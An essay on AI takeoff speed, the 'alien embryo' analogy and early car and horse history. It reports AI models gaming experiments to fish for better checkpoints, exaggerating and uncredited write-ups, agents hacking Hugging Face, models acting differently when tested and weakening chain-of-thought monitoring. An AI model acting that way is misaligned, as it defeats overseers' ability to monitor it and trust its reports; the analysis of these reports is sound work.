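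His account of animals is too simple, because apes do pass on some learning. The sanctuary chimpanzees, for example, learned to work a peanut machine by watching a trained female. The human leap was also slower than he implies, since people had modern-sized brains and some culture for hundreds of thousands of years before farming. These corrections don't help the case for a fast takeoff, because they make the human leap look less sudden.

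A better reply is that AI systems still lose most of what they work out during a task. A model that kept everything its many copies learned while working could improve much as humans did when culture began. It would probably gain much less than humans did, because its training already includes most of what people have written down.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. Progress could speed up sharply around the time AI contributes more to AI research than humans do. AI could also gather its own training data, for instance by running biology experiments far faster than people do. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to experiment on. Evidence about them has to come from laboratories and AI companies.

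### AI's passage through the human range

Past wars are a reasonable guide to how many people the next war will kill, but once a war is under way, reports from it are better evidence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this comparison when discussing AI's goals, and it applies equally well to the speed of AI progress. AI has now passed through part or all of the range of human ability in several subjects, so we can look at how long that took instead of inferring it from human evolution.

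Chess programs took decades, not "a few moments", to pass from weak amateur to champion. Mac Hack, a program from MIT, played in tournaments in 1967 at about the level of a modest club player. In 1983 Belle became the first program to earn a master's rating in the United States, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Language models improved at mathematics much faster than computers had improved at chess. In 2020 GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Even in those six years, there were several generations of models that were better than a schoolchild and worse than a mathematician.

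| Measure | Start | End | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Club player, 1967 | Beat the world champion, 1997 | 30 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 | Under 2 years |

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI reported the final score in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The apparent leap covers only the top of the human range, since most people could not solve a single Tier 4 problem. Epoch had also revised the problems in the meantime.

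Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many academic subjects. Phan and colleagues (2025), who report the 8% score in *Humanity's Last Exam*, kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so a low first score was close to guaranteed. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the later figure with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model in November 2026.

A percentage can also make steady improvement look sudden. A rise from 5% to 97.6% takes the odds of solving a problem from 1 to 19 against to about 41 to 1 in favour. Suppose, since this is an illustration and not the actual monthly record, that the odds improved by the same factor every month for 14 months. That factor would be about 1.6, and the score would be 18% after three months, 48% after six, 79% after nine and 94% after twelve. Anyone who looked only at the third and ninth months would see a breakthrough,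 even though the odds had improved at a constant rate.

### The steadier measures

METR measures a model's time horizon, which has no maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. By May 2026 the figure was about 12 hours. From 2022 to 2025 the horizon grew by factors of 8, 10 and 9 in successive years, which is very fast and fairly steady growth.

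Over a longer period, progress has sped up. Greenblatt puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. On a graph where each doubling takes up the same height, these results form a line that bends upwards, with no break like the one a sudden leap would produce.

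The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It is still untested whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

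Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch judged this ahead of trend. The jump is noticeable but tiny compared with the one the evolution argument predicts.

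### Research without an answer key

If AI's abilities extended to new fields as broadly as human abilities did, a model that excels at mathematics should be able to do original research in machine learning. Epoch tested this in October 2026 by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a trained model, with 3,000 hours of processor time each (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their results had to compete with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

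On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups exaggerated how new and useful the methods were.

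Two later models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method without saying so, but it still fell short. So carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty, as well as having one. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original studies rejected both results. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from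 Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

AI may nevertheless be speeding up research a good deal while people still direct it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October 2026 study at Anthropic as finding that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The evidence METR saw could be interpreted in several ways.

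This is the first of Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff. A factor of two is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 he estimates for culture, but it could grow, because faster research produces better AI researchers sooner. This is a better argument for a fast takeoff than the comparison with apes, and it doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Why the scores cannot decide it

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One more point on a benchmark may be a trivial improvement or an enormous one, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would matter more than any later improvement in the success rate. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so they cannot show whether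 progress has been smooth.

Whether human history looks gradual or sudden depends on what we measure. Brain volume grew fairly gradually over millions of years, while the energy people control rose mostly in the last few centuries. Even if AI repeated this history exactly, some measures of its progress would rise smoothly.

Steady time horizons therefore cannot rule out a sudden change in what AI can do in the world, and the FrontierMath scores cannot show that one has happened. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Work that developers can't easily score or train for would provide more informative evidence. If METR's staff went from finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful to preferring them over their own within a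 few months, without an unusual increase in computing power, that would look much more like the leap in human evolution.

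## The alien embryo: judging AI by its early form

Unlike human evolution, the alien embryo is a case whose outcome nobody has seen. On this argument, people who judge AI by its present form are like a biologist judging an unknown embryo. They see a system make silly mistakes and conclude that it will stay weak, or they find it polite and conclude that it will stay friendly.

Written as premises:

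1. The size, abilities and behaviour of an early embryo are a poor guide to the adult.
2. Biologists can predict the adult only because they have seen other adults of the species.
3. Nobody has seen a fully developed AI.
4. *Unstated:* today's AI is to later AI roughly what an embryo is to an adult.

Conclusion: the weakness or mildness of today's AI is poor evidence about later AI.

No well-known text makes the argument with the exact image of an alien embryo. The closest is *Prepare for arrival* (2022), an article that describes the first human-level AI as an alien species "hatched in a research lab". It claims that the alien will be intelligent and self-aware, which is more than an embryo would reveal.

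### From molluscs to tiger cubs

The English novelist Samuel Butler made a similar argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). A scholar in the novel warns that there is "no security" against machines becoming conscious "in the fact of machines possessing little consciousness now", since a mollusc does not have much either. He imagines someone observing the young Earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, who would have thought it impossible for such a cinder to produce conscious creatures. Butler had written about machines before, in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, but that letter is about control. It argues that machines were evolving as animals had, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

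Butler's scholar fears how fast machines are turning into something else, not any machine of his own day. His readers are so alarmed that they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler also includes an opponent who regards machines as extra limbs. A spade, for example, lengthens the digger's forearm. Limbs don't grow up to rival their owner, so this analogy competed with the scholar's from the start, and it fits a spade better.

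Like Butler's mollusc, the sea snail in a comparison by Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, would have to evolve, not just grow. Wiblin said that understanding future AI is a little like trying to work out how octopuses will think when they don't exist yet and we can study only their ancestor, the sea snail. Octopuses did not descend from sea snails, but the two groups share an ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. This shared ancestry strengthens his point, because someone watching that ancestor would have had to foresee both the octopus and the garden snail. A lineage is also a better match for AI than a single growing animal. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 as a new model, using what it had learned from GPT-3.

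Other versions use a young animal whose adult form everybody knows. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, repeated a comparison she had heard on an art podcast, that developing AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that may be charming now but could tear your face off as an adult. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CBS in 2025 that we are like someone with a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

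These comparisons resemble the embryo argument, but they suggest danger because they use an animal, such as a lion, that we already know grows up to be dangerous. Matthew Barnett has asked why Cotra's example shouldn't be a golden retriever.

The facts about chimpanzees are sound enough. In 2009 Travis, an adult chimpanzee who had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy, maimed a friend of his owner. Chimpanzees become dangerous as they mature because they grow very strong and the males start to compete for rank. A kind upbringing does not remove their inherited tendencies. The comparison would apply to AI only if AI had some tendency that training could not remove and that appeared only once the system was powerful.

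Breeders can change inherited tendencies. From 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues in Novosibirsk bred silver foxes, letting only the tamest reproduce. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. AI developers have more direct access than breeders, since they adjust the network itself, but both select for behaviour during a test. A fox pup cannot know what the test is for, but language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which is a better reason to distrust mild behaviour than the comparison with lions.

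### Why early embryos look alike

In 1828 the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer admitted that he had forgotten to label two small embryos preserved in alcohol and could no longer tell whether they were lizards, small birds or very young mammals. He held that an embryo first develops features that all vertebrates share, such as a stiff rod along the back, then those of its class, and finally those of its species. He also insisted that an embryo never passes through the adult forms of other animals, so a human embryo resembles a fish embryo for a while but never an adult fish.

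Vertebrate embryos look most alike partway through development. A frog's egg divides completely, while a chick begins as a small disc on top of a large yolk. The embryos then become more alike before diverging again, a pattern biologists call the hourglass model. At that middle stage, a vertebrate embryo has a head, a tail bud and a row of tissue blocks that will become muscle and vertebrae. Rachel VanCott used this likeness in a game for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, in which readers match embryos to adults. One of its photographs shows a human about 28 days after fertilisation.

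Rudolf Raff, a biologist at Indiana University who helped develop the model in the 1990s, explained the waist by how parts of the embryo depend on each other. In mid-development, regions that will later form separate organs still exchange signals across the whole body, so a mutation that alters one region is likely to damage several. Natural selection removes most of these mutations, so the stage stays much the same across species. Later in development, a change to a limb affects little else. In 2010, Kalinka and colleagues measured gene activity in the embryos of six fruit fly species and found that it differed least in mid-development, as the model predicts.

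Some biologists exaggerated how alike embryos look. Drawings Ernst Haeckel published in 1874 made the embryos of fish, chickens and humans look almost identical. In 1997, Richardson and colleagues compared real vertebrate embryos at roughly the same stage and found that some were more than ten times as long as others, and that the number of tissue blocks varied widely. An expert can therefore identify many embryos that would baffle a beginner, but only by comparing them with specimens whose species is already known.

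DNA does not remove this need, because nobody can work out an unfamiliar animal's body from its DNA sequence alone. A laboratory can match an embryo's DNA to that of a known species, or find the nearest relatives of a new species on Earth, but an alien would have no relatives to compare it with. Gronstal, on NASA's astrobiology site, uses caterpillars and tadpoles to show how drastically an animal can change. He also reports Raff's hope that studying development and evolution together could tell us something about what real aliens might be like.

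Eel larvae are a real case close to that of the alien embryo. In 1856 the naturalist Johann Kaup named a small, transparent, leaf-shaped fish as a new species, and zoologists took about forty years to establish that it was the larva of the European eel. In 1930 the Danish research ship *Dana* caught a similar larva off South Africa that was 1.8 metres long. A European eel grows from a larva of about 7.5 centimetres to an adult of perhaps 75. At that ratio, the *Dana* larva would have grown to 18 metres, and the expedition's zoologist Anton Bruun took seriously the idea that it was a young sea serpent. In 1970 David Smith identified larvae of this kind as the young of spiny eels, which do nearly all their growing as larvae.

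So the first two premises are true, at least for unknown species. But both eel larvae misled people, one by looking unlike anything familiar and the other by suggesting a monster.

### No adult form to grow into

The argument's weak point is its unstated premise that today's AI is like an embryo. A fertilised hen's egg carries an inherited programme that has long produced viable chickens. Temperature and nutrition matter, but the egg will either become a chicken or fail to develop. The alien embryo's adult form is therefore already largely determined by what is inside it, even though the biologist doesn't know what that form will be.

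AI has no developmental programme like an embryo's, and no adult stage at which the changes stop. Developers choose how large to make the next model, what data to train it on and which behaviour to reward, and they can decide not to build it. *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees that a developing intelligence will move towards human values or ways of thinking. It is not guaranteed to move away from them either. Because the outcome depends partly on what people do, they can reduce their uncertainty by making decisions as well as by watching.

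An embryo also does none of the adult's work, while AI already does much work that people pay for. Few people who have followed its recent results in mathematics will argue that AI must stay weak because it makes silly mistakes, so the analogy is less useful against that argument now than it was in the days of GPT-3. Whether AI's current mild behaviour will last is still an open question.

Forecasters also have a series of models to study, not just a single specimen, and some features of the series follow regular trends. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers accurately predicted the model's final error at guessing text, using much smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

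Another result from the same project fits the embryo argument much better. On one set of questions, a model had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds at the time, regardless of whether it won. OpenAI's larger models had done worse on these than its smaller ones. GPT-4, which was larger still, answered nearly all of them correctly, although anyone extending the trend would have expected it to do even worse.

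### In what sense AI is alien

The comparison with aliens became common in 2026, often without any mention of an embryo. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) covers a September interview with Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Life.ru's Russian-language report *«Довольно страшно»* (2026), Coxon said in the same interview that people quite aptly compare creating superintelligence to summoning an alien species, and that he found the idea of an alien mind we don't fully understand frightening enough without a specific scenario. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that Hinton told the *Guardian* a month later that humans are creating alien beings.

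"Alien" covers several different claims. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates three of them, and they are not equally well supported.

| What "alien" may mean | How well it fits current AI |
| --- | --- |
| A process unlike biological thinking produced it | Well |
| Something non-human lies behind its human-like manner | Researchers disagree |
| It has ideas that human experts would be unlikely to reach | Sometimes, though people can study the ideas afterwards |

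The second claim is often called the Shoggoth view, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the friendly assistant is a mask on a creature with its own aims. *Xeno-Interpretability* places the view at one extreme of a range of hypotheses about where a language model's apparent agency comes from.

The embryo argument requires that the early form tell us little about the later one, and none of the three quite meets that requirement. A system might be very strange and still develop predictably. Jakub Pachocki seems to think something like this in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published in September 2026 as OpenAI's chief scientist. He recalls realising in 2023 that machines smarter than people would arrive in his lifetime, and writes that "we already see the shape of these systems", which the biologist can't say about the adult that the embryo will become.

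The best objection to calling AI alien is that language models learn from human writing. A creature from another planet would know nothing of marriage, debt or sarcasm, but a model encounters all of them in training. There is evidence that this affects a model's internal workings as well as its vocabulary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity was the same in all three languages, as if the model had a general concept of smallness.

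But the same study found that the model added 36 and 59 in a much less familiar way. It ran two processes side by side, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method children learn at school, carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people but had not used the method. Familiar language is therefore good evidence that a model has absorbed human concepts, but weaker evidence that it reaches its answers as we do.

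### Grown, with partly visible workings

In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares describes AI as "grown" rather than "crafted". The embryo comparison holds up best on this point. An engineer who writes an ordinary program chooses each rule. To train a language model, developers start with billions of adjustable numbers, give the model a piece of text and have it guess what comes next. They then calculate which small change to each number would have improved the guess, apply the changes and repeat this an enormous number of times. The developers know this procedure exactly, but they have to study the finished model to find out which methods it uses.

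*Formal Raising* (2026) recounts that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to build a program like a child's mind and educate it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. He warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) objects that training is not growth in the biological sense. Training changes numbers stored on hardware that already exists, while an embryo "builds itself" out of living matter. The paper uses this difference to argue that an AI's drive to survive would be a simulation of the drive in living things. Whether or not that is right, the difference matters much less for predicting how an AI will behave. A goal imposed by training can still be one that nobody intended, and a system would act on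 it regardless of how its hardware came to exist.

Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese essay written in reply to Pachocki, makes a more relevant objection. It argues that describing AI as something that grew shifts responsibility away from its makers, because people control the data, the formula that scores the model's errors, the method of adjusting the model and the switch that stops training. The essay is also right that being unable to explain a system is different from being unable to control it. Brewers controlled fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. But they could rely on each batch behaving much like the last, while AI developers keep changing how they build their models. Control over training also did not stop OpenAI's agents from hacking the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026)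 mentions the incident among Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown.

We can check how far developers understand their models. In late 2026 they understood parts of them, and one of their most useful methods was becoming less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI relies heavily on reading it for signs of trouble. According to Huxiu, Pachocki reports that this works less well than it used to. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and the use of other software. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger models can work out more without writing anything down.

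Researchers can also look directly at the activity inside a model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they traced the sum. They reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

This is still far more access than a biologist has to a single embryo. Researchers can copy a model, run it a thousand times on the same question, alter one part and see what changes. If their methods improve, they may learn a great deal about each model before anyone relies on it. But even if they understood one model completely, they might not be able to predict how the next would behave, because its developers may train it differently.

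### Why the embryo gives no warning of danger

If early behaviour is poor evidence about later AI, that includes alarming behaviour. People who use the embryo argument to dismiss a model's good behaviour can't treat the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of what mature AI will do. They can reply that the two kinds of evidence differ, because one attack proves that such systems are able to attack, while no amount of good behaviour can rule out an attack. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that attacks by mature AI are likely.

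The biologist might sensibly keep the embryo in a sealed tank because the precaution is easy and a mistake could be terrible, but both of those claims need their own evidence. Life on Earth would not provide evidence of danger, because most animal species are insects or other small creatures that could never seriously hurt anyone. Someone who pictures a monster in the tank got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from films. To show that AI is dangerous and not just unpredictable, Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument that AI will not want what its makers intended.

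The claim behind the embryo analogy is that AI changes so much between generations that one model's behavior is weak evidence of how its successors will behave, especially successors with new abilities. Researchers could test this by recording, before they train a model, how they expect it to behave when it has new opportunities to cause harm, and then comparing the forecast with what it does. A long run of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to drop the embryo argument. OpenAI successfully predicted how well GPT-4 would guess text, but that is much easier to forecast than how a model will behave when it has new opportunities to cause harm.

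## How the first cars were judged

The car comparison is more informative than the alien embryo one because we know what became of the car, but not what the embryo will grow into. That also makes it easier to misuse, since people who know how a story ended tend to remember its beginning as sillier than it was. The usual story of the first cars is partly right. There is plenty of evidence that they were feeble, but it is harder to find evidence that sensible people laughed at them as toys, as they do in the usual story. Horses also took longer to disappear than the few decades given in most versions.

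### Fifty-four miles in the snow

On Thanksgiving Day 1895, the *Chicago Times-Herald* held the first car race in the United States, from Chicago to Evanston and back. Almost 80 entrants had promised to race, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, but after a heavy snowfall only six cars started and two finished. Frank Duryea's petrol car won in 10 hours and 23 minutes, averaging a little over five miles an hour. Some accounts give about seven, presumably because they leave out the stops. Scientific American's *The Chicago Times-Herald Motor Race*, published nine days after the race, reported that the car arrived "none the worse for the trying ordeal", but EyeWitness to History mentions numerous breakdowns and repairs.

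The race was an unusually hard test, because the storm had stopped even ordinary horse-drawn traffic in the district. Scientific American's *The Chicago Motocycle Race* reported that a petrol carriage had driven 727 miles that summer, from Paris to Bordeaux and back, in just over two days. That is about 15 miles an hour, three times Duryea's speed, so anyone who judged cars by the Chicago race alone would have badly underrated the best of them.

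Cars were also expensive and hard to keep running. According to Clemson University's *The Automobile*, American makers sold 4,192 cars in 1900 for an average of just over $1,000 each, about two years' pay for an ordinary worker. A couple who set out to drive to San Francisco in 1899 needed petrol and water every few miles.

### What people said at the time

Eleven days before the race, the *New York World* published an interview with Thomas Edison, which the blog Just A Car Guy (2026) reproduces. Edison thought "the horse is doomed" and expected a horseless vehicle to cost no more than a wagon and two horses within ten years. After the race, *Scientific American* concluded that the new machine "has come to stay". On 14 August 1898, the *San Francisco Call* announced that horses were about to leave the city streets, but admitted that people had seen cars as "curiosities" for the previous ten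 years and that cars used as cabs had attracted fewer passengers than expected.

Some doubters questioned only how far the change would go. Waterford Star's *The Horseless Carriage and The Farmer*, an Ontario editorial of July 1899, assured farmers that a wholly horseless age would never come, but predicted that horses would stop doing the drudgery in towns. A Washington horse dealer went further in 1900, telling a newspaper that anyone who thought the car would hurt the horse trade was looking at the question "cross-eyed" (reprinted in Ghosts of DC, 2018). He had an interest in saying so, but he also had evidence, because good carriage horses were selling for more than at any time in fifty years.

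The best-known sceptical verdict is a line attributed to the *Literary Digest* in 1899, that the horseless carriage would never "come into as common use as the bicycle". The quotation is second-hand, from True West, which gives no issue or page number. If it is genuine, the prediction wasn't foolish. True West says the United States had 4,000 cars and 10 million bicycles that year. American car registrations did not pass 10 million until 1922.

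The story of the banker is less reliable. In 1903, a banker supposedly advised the Detroit lawyer Horace Rackham not to invest in Henry Ford's new company, because the horse was here to stay and the car was "only a novelty". Rackham bought shares anyway and later sold them for $12.5 million. Bushnell tells the story in *The Truth About Henry Ford* (1922), an admiring biography published about twenty years after the event. Her chronology is poor, since she says the company drew up accounts in October 1902, eight months before it was incorporated. She also quotes Alexander Malcomson, Ford's early backer, who said he had heard more versions of the company's founding than a journalist could think up in a year.

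Much of the other evidence of ridicule is also recollection. In a memoir reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Get A Horse! America's Skepticism Toward the First Automobiles*, the car maker Alexander Winton remembered neighbours calling him a fool in the 1890s and his banker telling him, "I am disappointed in you". Pioneers who have become rich like to tell such stories, though the stories may still be true. A letter quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Highways to Heaven* is better evidence because it was written at the time, before cars went into mass production. Its writer was answering people who expected the industry to collapse as the bicycle boom had.

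There were sceptics, but the dated verdicts from 1895 to 1900 are more often enthusiastic than dismissive. A handful of clippings can't show what most people thought, and editors who print a long article about cars probably find them interesting. But the clippings do show that some serious people expected the car to succeed. Someone who defends AI by saying "they laughed at the car too" is relying on the worst-documented part of the car's early history.

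### From 8,000 cars to 23 million

The table gives car registrations from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997), with census population figures for comparison. The early numbers are partly estimates.

| Year | Cars registered in the US | People per car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 8,000 | About 9,500 |
| 1910 | 458,377 | About 200 |
| 1920 | 8.1 million | 13 |
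| 1929 | 23.1 million | 5 |

Registrations grew by about 50% a year in the first decade, when cars were still rare, then 33% in the second and 12% in the 1920s. But the 1920s added twice as many cars as the previous two decades together.

The average price of a car rose before it fell. Dividing the value of cars sold by their number in *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* gives about $2,100 for 1908, double the figure for 1900. In the autumn of 1908, Ford introduced the Model T at $850. In 1913 his engineers began moving the chassis past the workers on an assembly line, which cut the time needed to assemble one from about twelve and a half hours to an hour and a half. The open touring model cost $360 by 1916, and the cheapest version cost $260 by 1925. A forecaster who had extended the trend from 1900 to 1908 would have wrongly concluded that the car was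 becoming more of a luxury. Edison's prediction about the price came true, but roughly ten years later than he expected.

It was also hard to tell which kind of car would win. Of the 4,192 vehicles in the 1900 census, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and only 936 on petrol, according to Gizmodo. By 1914 about 99% had petrol engines. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, a newspaper article of August 1899, predicted a car for every man, asphalt streets and coin-operated charging points at the kerb, and confidently stated that electric cars would replace all the others. That prediction was sensible at the time, because steam cars used a lot of water and people feared their boilers would explode, while petrol cars were noisy and hard to crank.

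### What had to exist besides the car

Better engines explain only part of this growth. The Model T's engine produced about 20 horsepower from 1908 until production ended in 1927, but an owner could do far more with the car in 1925 than in 1909, mostly because of what other people had built in the meantime.

Bad roads were the largest part of the problem. The 1895 issue of Scientific American that covered the race also described a government estimate that hauling goods over American country roads cost $946 million a year, and that better roads might save two-thirds of that. The roads were bad for horses too, and cyclists had been campaigning for improvements since the 1880s. The first drive across the continent, by Horatio Jackson in 1903, took 63 days. Congress began paying for a share of state road-building in 1916, and the interstate highways did not get their main funding until 1956.

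Petrol was easier to get than electricity. Refineries already made it as a by-product of lamp oil, the Texas oil discoveries of 1901 helped to keep it cheap, and shopkeepers could sell it in cans anywhere. Electric cars, already limited by weak batteries, needed a supply of current, which about nine in ten American farms still lacked in 1930. The electric starter of 1911 then removed the need to crank petrol cars by hand, which helped them win out over electric cars.

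*Cars are Here to Stay* (Collier's, 1940) cites the editor Chris Sinsabaugh's view that the starter, balloon tyres (1922), four-wheel brakes and better petrol (both 1924), and safety glass (1926) made general acceptance of the car inevitable. All but the starter probably came too late to explain that acceptance, since Americans had already registered more than nine million cars by the end of 1921.

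Much of the sales and repair network came from older trades. Bicycle dealers sold many of the early cars, and the U.S. Census Bureau noted that many carriage and wagon makers had turned to making cars. Laws also had to change. In 1895 English law limited steam carriages on the road to four miles an hour, which made a proper race there impossible, but Parliament relaxed the rules the next year.

These parts strengthened one another. Cheaper cars brought more drivers, who wanted better roads. Drivers helped to pay for them through petrol taxes, which Oregon introduced in 1919 and every state had adopted by 1929. Better roads made a car worth buying for people who lived further out, and the extra sales let factories lower the price again. The car and its surroundings were each worth little without the other, as with human brains and culture. It took more than thirty years to get from the Chicago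 race to one car for every five Americans.

### What an observer could have foreseen

The early forecasts were good where the writers could count something. They knew how much a city horse ate, how much stable space it needed and how much manure it left in the street, so they could see that a cheap enough car would replace it. Scientific American correctly predicted cleaner streets.

The 1899 article also predicted less congestion, because a car took up about half the space of a horse and carriage. Each car did take up less space, but the number of vehicles grew so much that congestion did not fall. By 1922 a magazine writer was describing traffic that had outgrown the streets. The article's prediction of near-silent cities was also wrong, though it might have come true if the article had been right about electric cars and about how many there would be.

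Edison thought danger to life would be "much reduced", presumably because horses bolt and kick. By the end of the 1920s, road accidents were killing about 30,000 Americans a year. In September 1899, three weeks after the newspaper article appeared, an electric taxi in New York ran over Henry Bliss, the first person in the country known to have died after being hit by a car. Observers could infer very little from that one death about how dangerous 23 million cars would be.

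Suburbs were a little easier to predict because trams were already spreading cities outwards, and H. G. Wells predicted them in *Anticipations* (1901). As for the climate, Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896, a few months after the Chicago race, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. Someone could in principle have connected his result with the exhaust from Duryea's car, but to find it worrying they would also have had to imagine roughly a billion cars.

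### The same history with horses in it

For most of the age of steam, engines made more work for horses. The number of horses on American farms rose from 4.3 million in 1850 to 18.3 million in 1900, according to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925). Trains carried goods between stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. Solitary Way's *David Edgerton* (2008) reproduces an example from the historian David Edgerton, in which Britain's largest railway company still owned as many horses as locomotives in 1924, with 10,000 of each.

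| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Horses elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | 2.9 million |
| 1910 | 24.0 million | 3.2 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million | No figure |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | No figure |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | No figure |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | No figure |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | No figure |

The farm figures are from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007), and the others are from USDA. Kilby presents her figures as covering the whole equine population, but the 1920 figure is exactly the sum of USDA's counts of horses and mules on farms, so it leaves out animals in towns.

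Cars and lorries replaced town horses, while most farm horses were replaced later, by tractors. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of horses off farms fell by 46%, but the number on farms hardly changed. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when tractors outnumbered horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026). *Mule South to Tractor South* (Ellenberg, 2007) reports that mule numbers in the cotton states, where many people had expected mules to last, collapsed only after the Second World War.

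At first, the number of horses fell largely because farmers bred fewer of them. They bred only about half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918, according to the newspaper article *Decline of Horses*. Slaughter became important later. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 became animal food, compared with about 49% in 1956.

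People who knew horses well could misread their decline as it happened. In the 1920s the Missouri Agricultural Experiment Station examined records going back to 1867 and explained the weak horse market as part of a regular cycle of about 22 years. The past cycles were real, but they had all occurred before cheap tractors were available.

### Whether workers are like horses

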